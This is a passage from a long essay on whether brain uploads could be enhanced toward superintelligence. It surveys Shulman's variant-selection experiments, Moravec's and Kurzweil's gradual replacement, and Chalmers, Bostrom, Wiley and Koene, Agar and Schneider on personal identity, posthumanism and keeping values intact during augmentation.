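A standard statistical calculation, not taken from Shulman's paper, gives a rough idea of the gain from one round. If the variants' abilities follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 random variants is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in the number of variants tested therefore adds less than the previous one.

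The assumptions behind these figures are demanding:

- The variants remain sane. If 90% of a thousand go mad and the experimenters can tell which, they are choosing from 100, and the expected gain falls from 3.2 to 2.5. A variant that scores well and breaks down years later is a worse problem, because it may already be the template for the next generation.
- The test measures real ability. If scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with ability, the copy with the best score out of 1,000 is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The rest of its apparent advantage comes from luck or from a talent for tests.
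- The average variant is as good as the original. If alterations do harm on average, and the mean falls by two standard deviations, the best of 10 will typically be worse than the person the experimenters started with. The best of 1,000 will be only 1.2 standard deviations better.

The calculation also leaves out how large a standard deviation is. If the alterations typically change ability by only about one IQ point, the best of a thousand variants will be about three points better.

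The method is much more powerful if they can repeat it. Ten rounds, each starting from the previous winner and gaining as much as the first, would add 32 standard deviations. If each test lasts one subjective year, ten rounds at 100 times human speed would take about five weeks. If each test must last ten subjective years for harmful side effects to appear, the ten rounds would take a year. But later rounds may gain less than the first, because the easiest improvements may come first and changes that help separately may interfere with one another.

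### Letting uploads study their own code

Uploads could also study directly how their own minds work. The software that runs an upload contains the state of every simulated neuron, and a researcher could pause it, copy it, change one connection and run both versions. In the debate, Shulman expects such experiments to show precisely how human minds work, and thinks this knowledge would also help uploads write AI.

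However, a mind that can improve itself might not improve very far. In *Recursion, Magic*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky gives the example of an optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to do the same thing faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to find more speedups. Its total gain rises to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never passes 25%, because each improvement leads to another only a fifth as large.

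Yudkowsky contrasts this with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each fission caused 1.0006 further fissions on average, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky was writing about AI, but uploads that study themselves would face the same condition. Each discovery would have to make possible at least one more of similar value.

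Researchers would presumably learn a great deal in a short time from the first brain whose every neuron they could observe and alter. Discoveries might then slow, as they often do once a field has used up the gains from a new instrument. For superintelligence to follow, the pace of discovery would have to stay high until the uploads were well beyond human ability, and nobody knows whether it would.

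### Copies who accept deletion

Shulman's experiments need huge numbers of copies who will accept being deleted. He had raised this problem in 2008 in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, where he imagines a Google server farm running millions of copies of one programmer, Alice. A new programming language makes her skills obsolete, and copies of a cheaper programmer, Bob, are ready to replace her copies on the hardware. Shulman asks whether the Alices would accept their deaths peacefully, when most other uploads could expect the same fate. He argues that if owners had enough control to make them accept it, someone could use the same control to take over the world.

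Hanson answered in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* that ordinary people in poor societies have often accepted starvation, slavery and the killing of the old, and that most of those societies were not totalitarian. Owners might also offer obsolete uploads a retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world. They could avoid uploads who had rebelled in simulated tests, or let other copies of Alice own the hardware and decide when to switch it off.

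Shulman's 2010 paper explores a different solution, which is to copy people who don't mind being deleted. It defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some uploads might think they survive as long as a similar copy does. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other uploads might see deletion as death and accept it anyway. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if another copy could always take up her life's projects.

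Such a group could get more work out of its hardware without improving anyone's mind. It could save a worker's state when she is most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. It would help less with research that takes years of continuous thought, though the group could save new states as a copy learned.

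Shulman considers the repeated experiments on education and software more important, because their gains can accumulate. These experiments also give an advantage to large groups of related uploads. An alteration that helps Alice may do nothing for Bob, so a group made up entirely of Alice's copies can use everything it learns about her. The group could also limit its own numbers to keep profits high, without relying on patent courts.

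Even a modest advantage could let a superorganism outbid independent uploads for hardware. A country that banned the experiments might fall behind within weeks, since Shulman thinks upload economies could double in that time. Competition would then push everyone towards rapid enhancement, including risky alterations that might change what uploads care about.

Superorganisms could also make a pause easier to enforce. In Shulman's proposal, two hostile states could form joint inspection teams from copies of each side's most trusted people. Limiting the inspectors to short public messages would make it hard for them to pass secrets, and regularly resetting them to a saved state would erase what they had seen. A treaty that human governments could not verify might become practical once uploads existed, but the two sides would have to agree on it before either gained too large a lead.

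### Hanson's reply on superorganisms

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubted that the benefits of shared values would outweigh the drawbacks. Teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, and organisms more closely than species. To him, this suggests that agreement gets harder to maintain as groups grow. A group that keeps returning to one saved copy would also lose innovations. If one copy learns accounting and another learns chip design, there may be no way to merge what they know into a single mind. A copy that is good on average at both jobs will probably be worse at each than a specialist.

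He also argued that property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits more easily. A future copy could agree, before she was created, to start with certain resources and to have her life end when she could no longer pay for it. This requires some willingness to accept death, but much less than devotion to a superorganism does.

Hanson makes a reasonable case that superorganisms would not grow to the size of a civilisation, but his reply does not show that enhancement would be slow. If copies can agree by contract to be deleted, a laboratory can test thousands of variants without a superorganism. Uploads who resist deletion would obstruct Shulman's experiments, and Hanson's contracts would help to overcome that resistance.

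His point about lost innovations is a better argument for a longer interval. Researchers who return to a saved state every few hours forget what they have understood, unless they write it down well enough for the next copy to use. A laboratory could avoid this by letting its researchers live for decades, but they would then lose the uniformity that made them easy to trust.

### Breeding uploads, and who would do it first

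Other writers have turned Shulman's experiments into an explicit programme of evolution. Engineers would vary uploads, select for general intelligence, and repeat until the uploads understood themselves well enough to take over the process. A more cautious version would stop when the uploads were only somewhat more capable than humans and ask them to work on safe AI instead.

Contrary to one objection, someone who could breed a better mind would not necessarily understand intelligence well enough to build AI directly. Farmers bred better cattle long before anyone knew about genes, because they could recognise a good cow. Breeders of uploads could do the same only as long as they could recognise a better mind. People can check a proof they could not have found, so progress in mathematics would be fairly easy to measure. Judging political advice from a much wiser mind would be harder.

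Another objection is that enhancement could begin before anyone uploads a human. Laboratories would probably emulate monkeys first and could breed the emulations. If breeding worked, they might know how to enhance a human upload before they had one, and the interval between the first human upload and superintelligence could be very short. They might even reach superintelligence from an animal brain. But a monkey can't explain what a change did to its thinking, and changes that improve its performance might not work on the parts of the brain that people use for language or mathematics.

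Critics of Hanson's timetable point out that brain research might also help AI first. The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true upload could increase its own intelligence by modifying itself. But it argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would mostly give AI developers new ideas. If they used those ideas to build superintelligent AI, the copied workers in Shulman's argument would arrive too late to matter.

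### Is superintelligence inevitable once uploading works?

Shulman's argument depends on hardware, money, cooperative copies and continued improvements. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) make a much stronger claim in a passage on safety in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, where they write that it is "inevitable that whole brain emulation will lead to superintelligence". They reason that an upload would have perfect memory, would process in a fraction of a second what takes people hours, and would probably have internet access. They ask what could stop it from surpassing its creators.

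The claim about memory contradicts their own description of an upload. They assume a one-to-one copy indistinguishable from the original brain, and such a copy would forget names and misremember conversations just as the original did. The computer could store the upload's past states perfectly, but the upload could not recall them at will without a new kind of memory. Adding one would be a redesign, which is the step the passage is supposed to explain.

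An upload's speed depends on the machine running it. Doing several hours' thinking in under a second requires running many thousands of times faster than a person, while a detailed upload on today's fastest supercomputer might run far slower than a person. Hardware may improve enough, but the passage gives no reason to expect it. It also doesn't explain why a faster mind would become more intelligent, which Chalmers and Hutter both treat as uncertain. Internet access gives the upload little advantage, since its creators have it too.

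Improvement also requires someone to find changes that work, test them and keep the upload sane. Shulman at least describes how a project might do this. Feygin and colleagues don't in this passage, although they come closer in their abstract, where they call it "likely" that uploads would quickly evolve or that someone would modify them. "Inevitable" also sets no time limit. The prediction would still be true if uploads took ten thousand years to reach superintelligence.

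An upload might not surpass its creators, at least for a time, if its owner prefers a predictable worker, a government forbids the experiments, or the upload refuses to have its mind altered. Feygin and colleagues want the world to choose together the first person to upload. A world that could agree on that might also agree on when, or whether, to enhance her.

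## Replacing and improving a brain part by part, from Moravec to Chalmers

Hanson and Shulman both start with a finished upload and ask what happens next. An older idea is to replace a living brain part by part, which would make uploading and enhancement one process if each new part were an improvement. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the best-known version of this surgery in his book *Mind Children* (1988). The inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted that improvement would begin long before the transfer was complete. Chalmers has argued that a patient would probably survive gradual replacement, but his argument requires each new part to do exactly what the old one did.

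### Moravec's surgery

In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) expects machines to overtake people. He thinks a very long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". He considers two easier ways to keep up and rejects both. Genetic engineers could design better brains, but neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while computer components already switched billions of times a second when he was writing. Surgeons could move a brain into a robot body, but the brain's intelligence would be as limited as before.

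So the mind has to leave the brain. In the imagined procedure, the patient lies awake next to a computer with no program yet. A robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of her brain, scans the first few millimetres and writes a program that models them. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the tissue and send the program's output to the rest of her brain. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When her skull is empty, the surgeon disconnects her old body, which dies, and connects the computer to a new one.

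In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec describes a version that replaces clumps of about 100 neurons instead of layers. A human brain would contain about 860 million of these clumps, so a surgeon who spent one second on each would need 27 years.

So far the patient is no more capable. The computer's speed control stays at "slow" throughout the operation because the program has to keep pace with the remaining tissue. If a simulated layer ran a thousand times too fast, it would send its signals long before the neighbouring neurons could use them. The speed-up therefore has to wait until the whole brain has been replaced. The patient then turns the control to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster, so this part of the interval lasts only a moment.

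The patient soon begins to redesign her own mind. Moravec writes that she would have hours to deal with events that once demanded an instant reaction. He exaggerates slightly, since at that speed a cup that takes half a second to fall would seem to take about eight minutes. She would soon get bored, so one of her first changes would be to make herself slower to get bored. She would then enlarge her short-term memory, and her long-term memory too, because each calendar month would hold about 83 years of experience. Eventually people would exchange memories and skills so freely that they would mostly remember other people's lives.

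Moravec assumes that the patient would know how to make these changes. Her surgeon writes the programs using "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture." If the surgeon had instead copied her brain without understanding it, as the Oxford roadmap proposes, she would not know how to make them. Enhancement follows uploading so soon in Moravec's story because of the surgeon's knowledge, and a surgeon who had it could scan the whole brain at once and enhance the patient just as quickly.

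Moravec does allow one kind of improvement during the transfer. In the version with clumps, the surgeon occasionally merges several simulations into one more efficient program. Moravec compares such shortcuts to a story about the young Gauss, who quickly added the numbers from 1 to 100 by noticing that they form fifty pairs that each sum to 101. A merged program would likewise produce the same result with less computation, but it wouldn't make the patient any more capable.

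A better example of a single process comes from Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, which Moravec summarises. An old woman with advancing senility connects her brain to a computer network and writes routines to replace her abilities as she loses them. The routines work so well that she seems extraordinarily quick in the network. She hopes to finish replacing her abilities before her body dies. For her, replacement and improvement are one task, because she has to write each replacement anyway and can make it better than the original.

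Moravec suggests a surgical equivalent, in which a surgeon would cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and connect the cut ends to a computer. At first the computer would only relay signals between the halves and learn from them. Later it would add signals of its own, and as the brain aged, the computer would take over whatever the brain could no longer do.

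### Kurzweil's merger

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil puts improvement first. His forecast relies mainly on nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that would travel through the brain's capillaries, connect people's brains to one another over the internet, and greatly expand human intelligence. He thought the technology would mature in the 2020s and that human intelligence would become mostly nonbiological in the 2030s, because machines would double in capability every year while brains stayed the same.

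As an invented example, suppose that a woman's implants begin with a thousandth of her brain's capacity and double every year. After ten years they match her brain, and after twenty they have a thousand times its capacity. If her brain then died, she would lose only about 0.1% of her total capacity, even though nobody had uploaded her mind.

But that 0.1% might include everything she remembers about her childhood and everyone she loves. In that case, the very powerful machine left after her brain died would not preserve her. To do that, it would have to take over what is in her brain as well as add to it. Kurzweil describes a separate step for this, in which billions of nanobots would scan the brain from inside and engineers would re-create it in "a more capable computing substrate". This is an ordinary upload that comes after years of enhancement, so his forecast fits the "enhancement first"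 order better than the single process.

The merged mind would also have a speed limit until it was uploaded. By Kurzweil's figures, connections between neurons handle about 200 transactions a second, which makes them at least a million times slower than electronics. If a tenth of the time she spends on a thought goes to steps that only her neurons can perform, even infinitely fast implants could make her only ten times faster. A larger speed-up would require her thoughts to bypass her brain, which would make it harder to say that she is the one thinking them.

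Kurzweil expected researchers to have effective models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s. When his interviewer asked whether engineers would then copy a brain into a supercomputer, he preferred to say that they would fully understand the brain's methods. They are still far from that, since nobody has yet completely emulated even a worm.

His forecasts about computing have held up better. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the first book came out. He still expects the merger around 2045 and now describes it as adding layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, with millions of times the computing power of a brain. But cheaper computing doesn't give engineers a way to connect those layers to a brain.

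### What brain implants can do

Brain implants in 2026 mostly restore abilities that people have lost. Cochlear implants turn sound into signals for the auditory nerve, and deep brain stimulators reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Other implants read activity from the cortex and let paralysed people control a cursor or speak through a computer. The device that Neuralink first implanted in a patient in January 2024 has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. The patient could use it to play chess, but it did not help him choose his moves.

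The closest thing to one of Moravec's replacement parts is an experimental memory implant that Robert Hampson and colleagues described in 2018, although it assisted brain tissue rather than replacing it. The researchers worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. They modelled how one group of cells there responds to another when a patient remembers something correctly. When they stimulated the tissue with the pattern the model predicted, the patients did about 35% better on memory tests.

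Even so, repair and improvement were already hard to separate in this experiment. A model of the cells' average behaviour would have been a more faithful copy, but the researchers modelled the cells at their best because they wanted to help the patients. People who build replacement parts will often have the same reason to improve on the original.

### Dave's hundred months

Gradual replacement appeals to many people because it seems less like dying than copying does. In *celebrating*, an essay for the fifteenth anniversary of the 2005 book, Kurzweil imagines a copy of himself that has all his memories but immediately starts living its own life. He concludes that the copy is someone else, so destroying the original would kill him, even if nobody else noticed. But gradual replacement would also leave the same new system and no original, so it is hard to see how only one of the two routes could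 kill him.

Chalmers tries to show that someone could survive gradual replacement, and he begins with consciousness. He supposes that each artificial part responds to its neighbours exactly as the old part did, so the person behaves just as before. Her consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one part would have to end it. Chalmers divides that part into smaller ones and asks the question again, until replacing a single neuron or something even smaller would have to end her consciousness. He finds this extremely unlikely.

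If her consciousness faded, she would at some stage see only in black and white, for example, but still describe the colours of a sunset and sincerely believe she saw them. She would be badly wrong about her own experience, even though her mind worked perfectly well. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that she would most likely remain fully conscious.

A conscious upload might still be someone else. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that works in the same way. Daveₙ is the person who exists after n months. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

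1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if a is b and b is c, then a is c. The first is plausible because replacing 1% of a brain with an exact equivalent seems too small a change to end anyone's life. Someone who rejects the first premise would eventually have to claim that replacing a single neuron can kill, and then the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people all the time. One could say instead that Dave survives a little less each month. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain would then seem to be gradually killing everyone.

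Chalmers then shortens the process to hours, minutes and seconds. He can't see why a faster schedule should matter in principle, which suggests that Dave would also survive if surgeons replaced his whole brain at once.

One argument against surviving destructive uploading starts with a laboratory that scans Dave without harming him and runs the result. The original, BioDave, keeps his body, house and friends, and it seems natural to say that the upload, DigiDave, is not Dave. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, killing BioDave shouldn't turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking a person could survive destructive uploading but would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading and considers it the safest method.

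### When the new part is better

Both of Chalmers's arguments depend on exact replacement. Now suppose that each monthly replacement also makes Dave 5% better at keeping several ideas in mind. If the gains compound, he is about 130 times better after 100 months.

The logic of the second premise still holds, but the first loses most of its support. Dave no longer behaves as he would have without surgery, and he can't honestly say that everything seems the same. The comparison with ordinary cell turnover is also weaker, because new matter in the brain usually does the same job as the old. The first premise might still be true, but only if a person can survive improvements of this size, which the argument would have to show.

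The argument about consciousness also becomes weaker when the new parts improve on the old ones. If every part is an exact duplicate, Dave's reports can't change, so losing any experience would leave him strangely out of touch with himself. But suppose the fortieth part lets him see colours that no human has seen, and he reports the change. He could be losing the experience of sound at the same time. His reports are now supposed to change, and no one can tell which of them reflect new experiences and which are only outputs of the new part.

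The original argument still helps, because if an exact silicon duplicate would keep Dave conscious, silicon itself doesn't prevent consciousness. An improved silicon part is then no more suspect than a biological part that a drug had improved by the same amount. Similarly, if replacing his neurons wouldn't kill Dave, the only remaining question is whether changing so much would, and someone who enhanced a living brain would face that question too. So in principle, uploading and enhancing at once adds no danger that neither step has alone.

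In practice, improving parts while replacing them adds a serious problem. Moravec's surgeon knows that a program works because its outputs match those of the tissue it replaces. An improved part would fail this test by design. If the patient presses the button and notices a difference, the cause could be the improvement or a fault, and the surgeon is about to destroy the tissue that could show which. If Dave becomes impatient with his children in month 60, any of the sixty altered parts could be responsible, alone or in combination.

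The surgeon could replace each part exactly, check it, and improve it a month later, while still replacing the rest of the brain. Dave would be partly uploaded and partly enhanced for years, but no part would be replaced and improved at the same time. He would still have to wait for any large speed-up. If the surgeon made all the exact replacements before starting on improvements, and worked at the same rate, the whole process would take 200 months instead of 100. But there would then be a working upload of the original Dave to go back to if the improvements went wrong.

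### Is continuity at each stage enough?

Chalmers briefly discusses enhancement separately from uploading. He supposes that someone enhances a mind, "before or after uploading", until it has a wholly different architecture. If the changes come one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity from each stage to the next, he thinks it is reasonable to hold that the original person survives.

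This standard allows each stage to differ from the last, so it fits improved parts better than the argument about Dave does. But small changes can add up to a complete one. Suppose Dave starts with whatever psychological features make him who he is, and each stage preserves 99% of those that remain. He keeps about 37% of them after 100 stages and about 1% after 460.

Philosophers have known about the problem since 1785, when Thomas Reid described a brave officer who had been flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard. The officer still remembered the flogging when he won his first honours in battle. As an old general, he remembered the battle but not the flogging. If memory makes someone the same person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Philosophers who accept chains of memory avoid this contradiction because the officer links the general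 to the boy. However, a chain with enough steps can link almost anyone to anyone.

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) imagines a man called Joe Bloggs gradually turning into the composer Joseph Haydn, or someone just like him. Bostrom doubts that Bloggs would survive, however gradual the change, because he would have to lose his memories, goals and personality. Yet each stage could be reasonably continuous with the one before, so if that continuity were enough for survival, Bloggs would survive as Haydn.

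So continuity between neighbouring stages probably isn't enough. Something of the original has to last through all of them. Bostrom lists conditions under which the case for survival would be strongest:

- The person gains abilities without losing old ones, and can still use the old ones from time to time.
- The change happens gradually, over an extended period.
- The person freely and competently chooses every step.
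- She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires, and also many of her relationships.
- The change fits the story of her life as she understands it.

He doesn't think a person has to meet every condition, and he warns against setting a stricter standard than people apply to emigration or religious conversion. But several of the conditions count against making all the changes in a single operation. A patient who agrees once to a hundred improved parts has not chosen each step, and by the fiftieth part she may no longer be the person who consented.

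Relationships also limit the speed of enhancement. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed could spread her enhancement over ten years of her own life and finish in less than four calendar days. The change would be gradual for her, but her husband would see her become very different within days. To keep her old relationships, she would have to slow down to calendar time or wait for the people she loves to upload too.

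Some improvements might not be possible in small steps. A mechanic can replace every part of a petrol engine while keeping the car usable between repairs, but can't turn the engine into an electric motor that way, because most of the halfway stages wouldn't run. If a superintelligent architecture differs that much from a human one, Chalmers's condition may be impossible to meet.

### Is gradual replacement really safer?

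Chalmers's preference for gradual replacement is common, but Wiley and Koene (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that it is a mistake. They claim that if gradual replacement and a destructive scan both worked perfectly and produced the same artificial brain down to the last atom, a patient would survive either both procedures or neither. They are responding to people who think she would survive only the gradual replacement.

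Wiley and Koene connect gradual replacement with scanning and copying through a third procedure, in which devices next to every neuron all take over at the same instant. This differs from scanning and copying mainly in distance, because the copy may be across the room, while each device is within about a tenth of a millimetre of its neuron. Wiley and Koene calculate that even these displacements add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres across a whole brain. They ask at what distance the person would no longer survive, and why a slightly closer copy should preserve more of the person than an otherwise identical one further away.

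Instant and slow replacement differ only in speed, and even slow replacement involves many neurons every second. Replacing a whole brain in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and replacing 1% of Dave's brain a month means about 330 a second. Wiley and Koene see no reason why survival should depend on this rate. They think it simpler to assume that neither distance nor speed matters, since no one could tell by measuring the finished brain which procedure had produced it.

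The total of thousands of kilometres is not convincing, because no part of the mind travels more than a fraction of a millimetre. The appeal to identical results is also weaker than it looks. Survival may depend on history, just as a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. Chalmers makes much the same point about a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. Killing the twin would leave Chalmers alive, and the twin's survival would not make killing Chalmers harmless.

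But Wiley and Koene do show that the common preference for slow replacement over scanning has little support. Someone who thinks that history matters should be able to explain why slow replacement is the right kind of history and a scan isn't. The best answer is probably the one Chalmers offers on the pessimist's behalf, that the intermediate stages pass identity from one system to the next, though Wiley and Koene would ask how many stages that takes.

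If they are right, Dave loses the main reason to have his brain replaced while he is using it. He could have it scanned all at once, wake up with the same abilities, and decide about enhancement later. This weakens the case for uploading and enhancing in a single process, which appeals most to people who fear that a scan would kill them.

Wiley and Koene deliberately leave out practical safety, where the comparison is less clear. A patient in gradual surgery can stop if something feels wrong, but she may be left with a half-replaced brain that only her surgeon can maintain. With a scan, technicians can correct a faulty model and run it again from the same data, but they can't repeat the scan if it missed something.

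### Is becoming posthuman worth wanting?

Neither surgery is much use to someone who doesn't want to become superintelligent. Bostrom argues that most people could have good reason to want something similar, namely to become posthuman. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. On this definition, a 170-year-old in perfect health would be posthuman even if her mind were ordinary.

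Bostrom thinks that some of the many lives beyond human capacities are probably very good. He compares people to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A hermit climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. Even before anyone had explored these places, it would be reasonable to expect some of what he saw to be valuable.

He answers the worry about identity by pointing out that everyone has already been through a radical enhancement. Adults have far greater abilities than infants and remember almost nothing of infancy, yet nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up. He argues that if people normally matured into posthumans, failing to do so would seem like a misfortune.

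This works well for moderate enhancement. It is less convincing for superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. If a series of improvements turned a mouse into a physicist, it would be hard to explain what the mouse had gained, since the physicist would not care about anything the mouse had wanted. An infant also has few plans or commitments to lose, unlike an adult, who may be married or partway through writing a novel.

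In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement. He thinks that what is valuable for someone depends partly on what kind of being they are, so experiences that would be wonderful for a posthuman may not be worth having for a human who gives up human experiences to get them. Bostrom had already considered a similar objection, that turning into a rhododendron would do a clover no good, and replied that people, unlike plants, can take an interest in things beyond their present way of life. Agar's objection is strongest where enhancement takes something away. A woman who still enjoys dinner with her old friends after being enhanced has given up much less than one who now finds them dull.

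Agar also objects to uploading itself, in an argument he calls Searle's wager. If Searle is right that uploads have no minds, destroying the brain to upload it kills the person. If Searle is wrong, the upload gains something, but by then medicine may offer people with biological brains long and healthy lives as well. Agar concludes that the possible gain isn't worth the risk of death.

Whether uploading is a good bet depends on what the upload gains. If Dave thinks uploading has a 90% chance of working and cares only about the average outcome, it is worthwhile if life as an upload would be more than about 11% better than his current life. Few people would accept a 10% chance of death for that. They might accept it for superintelligence, or if they were dying anyway. The wager therefore gives healthy people little reason to upload without enhancement, which may do more to link the two steps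 than any technical reason.

Susan Schneider, another philosopher, is more worried about survival than about what is valuable. In *Artificial You* (2019) she criticises the view that a person is a pattern that can move from one medium to another, which Moravec calls pattern identity. Enhancement changes the pattern, so the view's defenders need to explain which changes a person can survive. She thinks that nobody has a satisfactory answer, and that people should be very cautious about procedures that might kill them without anyone noticing.

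Schneider, writing with Joseph Corabi, has also questioned how a person could jump from a brain to a computer without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene answer that minds have no location. Her objection to enhancement doesn't depend on this point and is much harder to answer. Moravec nearly concedes it when he writes that no immortal could survive unchanged and that all development can be seen as "incremental death and new birth".

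### What the theories of identity imply

Philosophers disagree about what survival consists of. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological theory, 17% accepted or leaned towards a biological one, and 12% thought identity was a further fact beyond body and psychology. These theories have different consequences for someone choosing whether to upload and enhance their mind in one operation or two.

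Biological theories of personal identity hold that a person survives only if a living brain or body survives intact. If one of them is true, no upload is the original person, regardless of the speed or order of the steps. Kurzweil's implants would be safe as long as they only added to the brain, so the best plan would be to enhance the brain without uploading it. Combining enhancement with uploading would be a bad idea, because it would be hard to tell which operation had killed the patient if each one made her feel better.

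On a psychological theory of personal identity, a faithful upload is harmless and enhancement is the dangerous step. A single process that uploaded and enhanced a person could preserve her if enough of her memories, desires and plans lasted to the end. Uploading her first and enhancing her later would be safer, because she could check whether the copy was faithful before changing it, and could make the changes slowly enough to keep what she cared about.

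A closest-continuer theory holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Suppose technicians follow the two-step plan by uploading Dave destructively, saving a backup, and then enhancing the upload. If they later run the backup, it resembles Dave more than the enhanced upload does, so Dave may survive as the backup. The enhanced upload would then stop being Dave because of something that happened on another machine. Someone who believed this might prefer to upload and enhance Dave in a single process with no backup, though most people would probably take it as a reason to doubt the theory.

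If survival depends on an unbroken stream of consciousness, the patient should stay awake throughout, as Moravec's patient does. She could be uploaded and enhanced in the same process, provided that no improvement required switching her off. Shulman's method of testing thousands of variants and starting again from the best would not preserve her unless her stream of consciousness could divide.

Derek Parfit thought that what matters is psychological connection and continuity, not identity. These can hold to different degrees and with more than one later person. On this view, Dave can ask how much of himself he is willing to give up for greater intelligence, and stop before he loses more than that, without having to find the exact month at which he would cease to exist. This is easier if he can decide on each improvement separately.

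If there is a further fact about identity, it need not depend on the order or speed of the steps, and trying the procedure wouldn't reveal it. An upload, enhanced or not, would remember being Dave and say that he had survived, whether or not he had. Waiting between the steps would let us check whether the copy works as the original did, but we still couldn't tell whether Dave had survived.

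## Enhancing an upload without losing its values

A woman might survive uploading and enhancement, whatever survival consists of, and still come to care about different things. Her family would be troubled by the change, and if she had become superintelligent, everyone else would have reason to worry too.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sees enhancement as an opportunity as well as a danger. If someone's motives are already acceptable, raising her abilities might produce a superintelligence with acceptable motives. He calls this method augmentation.

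### Starting from someone trustworthy

The usual alternative is to build an AI from scratch and give it goals, which is hard because a small mistake in describing a goal can have enormous effects. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to create as much pleasure as possible. To save computing power, it runs only the reward circuits of the minds it makes, without memory, language or perception. If its theory of pleasure is slightly wrong, it fills the universe with computations without any feeling. Most people would call that a disaster, even though they couldn't fully define pleasure either.

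Augmentation relies on values people already have, so nobody has to write them down. It could work for uploads, people with biologically enhanced brains and even organisations, but not for an AI built from scratch. Bostrom thinks it looks more attractive the less promising the other methods seem. He also points out that there may be no choice, because many of the methods meant for AI will be of no use if uploads become superintelligent first.

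He has two main worries. An imperfect upload might keep a person's intellect but lose part of her personality. Human motivation is evolved, complicated and poorly understood, so it might not stay intact through a huge rise in ability. An AI with a clean mathematical design would be stranger but might be easier to inspect. A commenter in *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group's discussion of this part of the book, concludes that an engineered AI with years of testing could be safer to augment than an upload, and notes that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically.

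In his blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), John Danaher adds that augmentation may magnify a person's existing flaws. He writes that it might be wonderful to augment Florence Nightingale and a nightmare to augment Hitler. Most flaws are harder to spot than Hitler's. Suppose a surgeon is kind to her patients but slightly contemptuous of anyone who disagrees with her. She does little harm in a hospital, and her colleagues might well nominate her for augmentation, but as a superintelligence she could overrule everyone.

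The people who volunteer may not be the best candidates either. Early uploading would be dangerous, so it would attract people who take large risks. They might take risks with their values as well.

### Why brains are hard to upgrade

Yudkowsky argues in his January 2009 essay *Growing Up is Hard* that even the right person would be hard to enhance. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are now, so a large change to one part can make the rest work badly, even if the change would be an improvement on its own.

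Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, in which people lack a small piece of chromosome 7. They are extremely sociable, and as children they don't show the normal fear of strangers. They often speak early and have large vocabularies, but some never learn basic arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon noticed that the back of their cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are not. He suggests that signals from the frontal lobes, including some social emotions, therefore dominate the rest. If he is right, a change in the brain's proportions is enough to alter whom a child trusts, even though no part has grown. Yudkowsky argues that practice would hardly explain the missing fear, even if people with the syndrome talk well because they practise the one thing they can do.

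An engineer who enlarged an upload's frontal cortex to make her better at planning could also change her social emotions. Natural selection has tested human brains on billions of people, but only under the conditions those people met. Yudkowsky cites psychosis as a sign of how narrow those conditions are, since a chemical imbalance in the brain too subtle for researchers to pin down can apparently cause it. A commenter in *Superintelligence 22*, a later discussion by the same reading group, similarly says of uploads that brains cope fairly well with ageing and internal bleeding, but that none of our ancestors faced direct editing of any part of the mind.

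Changes may also add up badly. A brain that has adapted to five alterations may have no tolerance left for the sixth.

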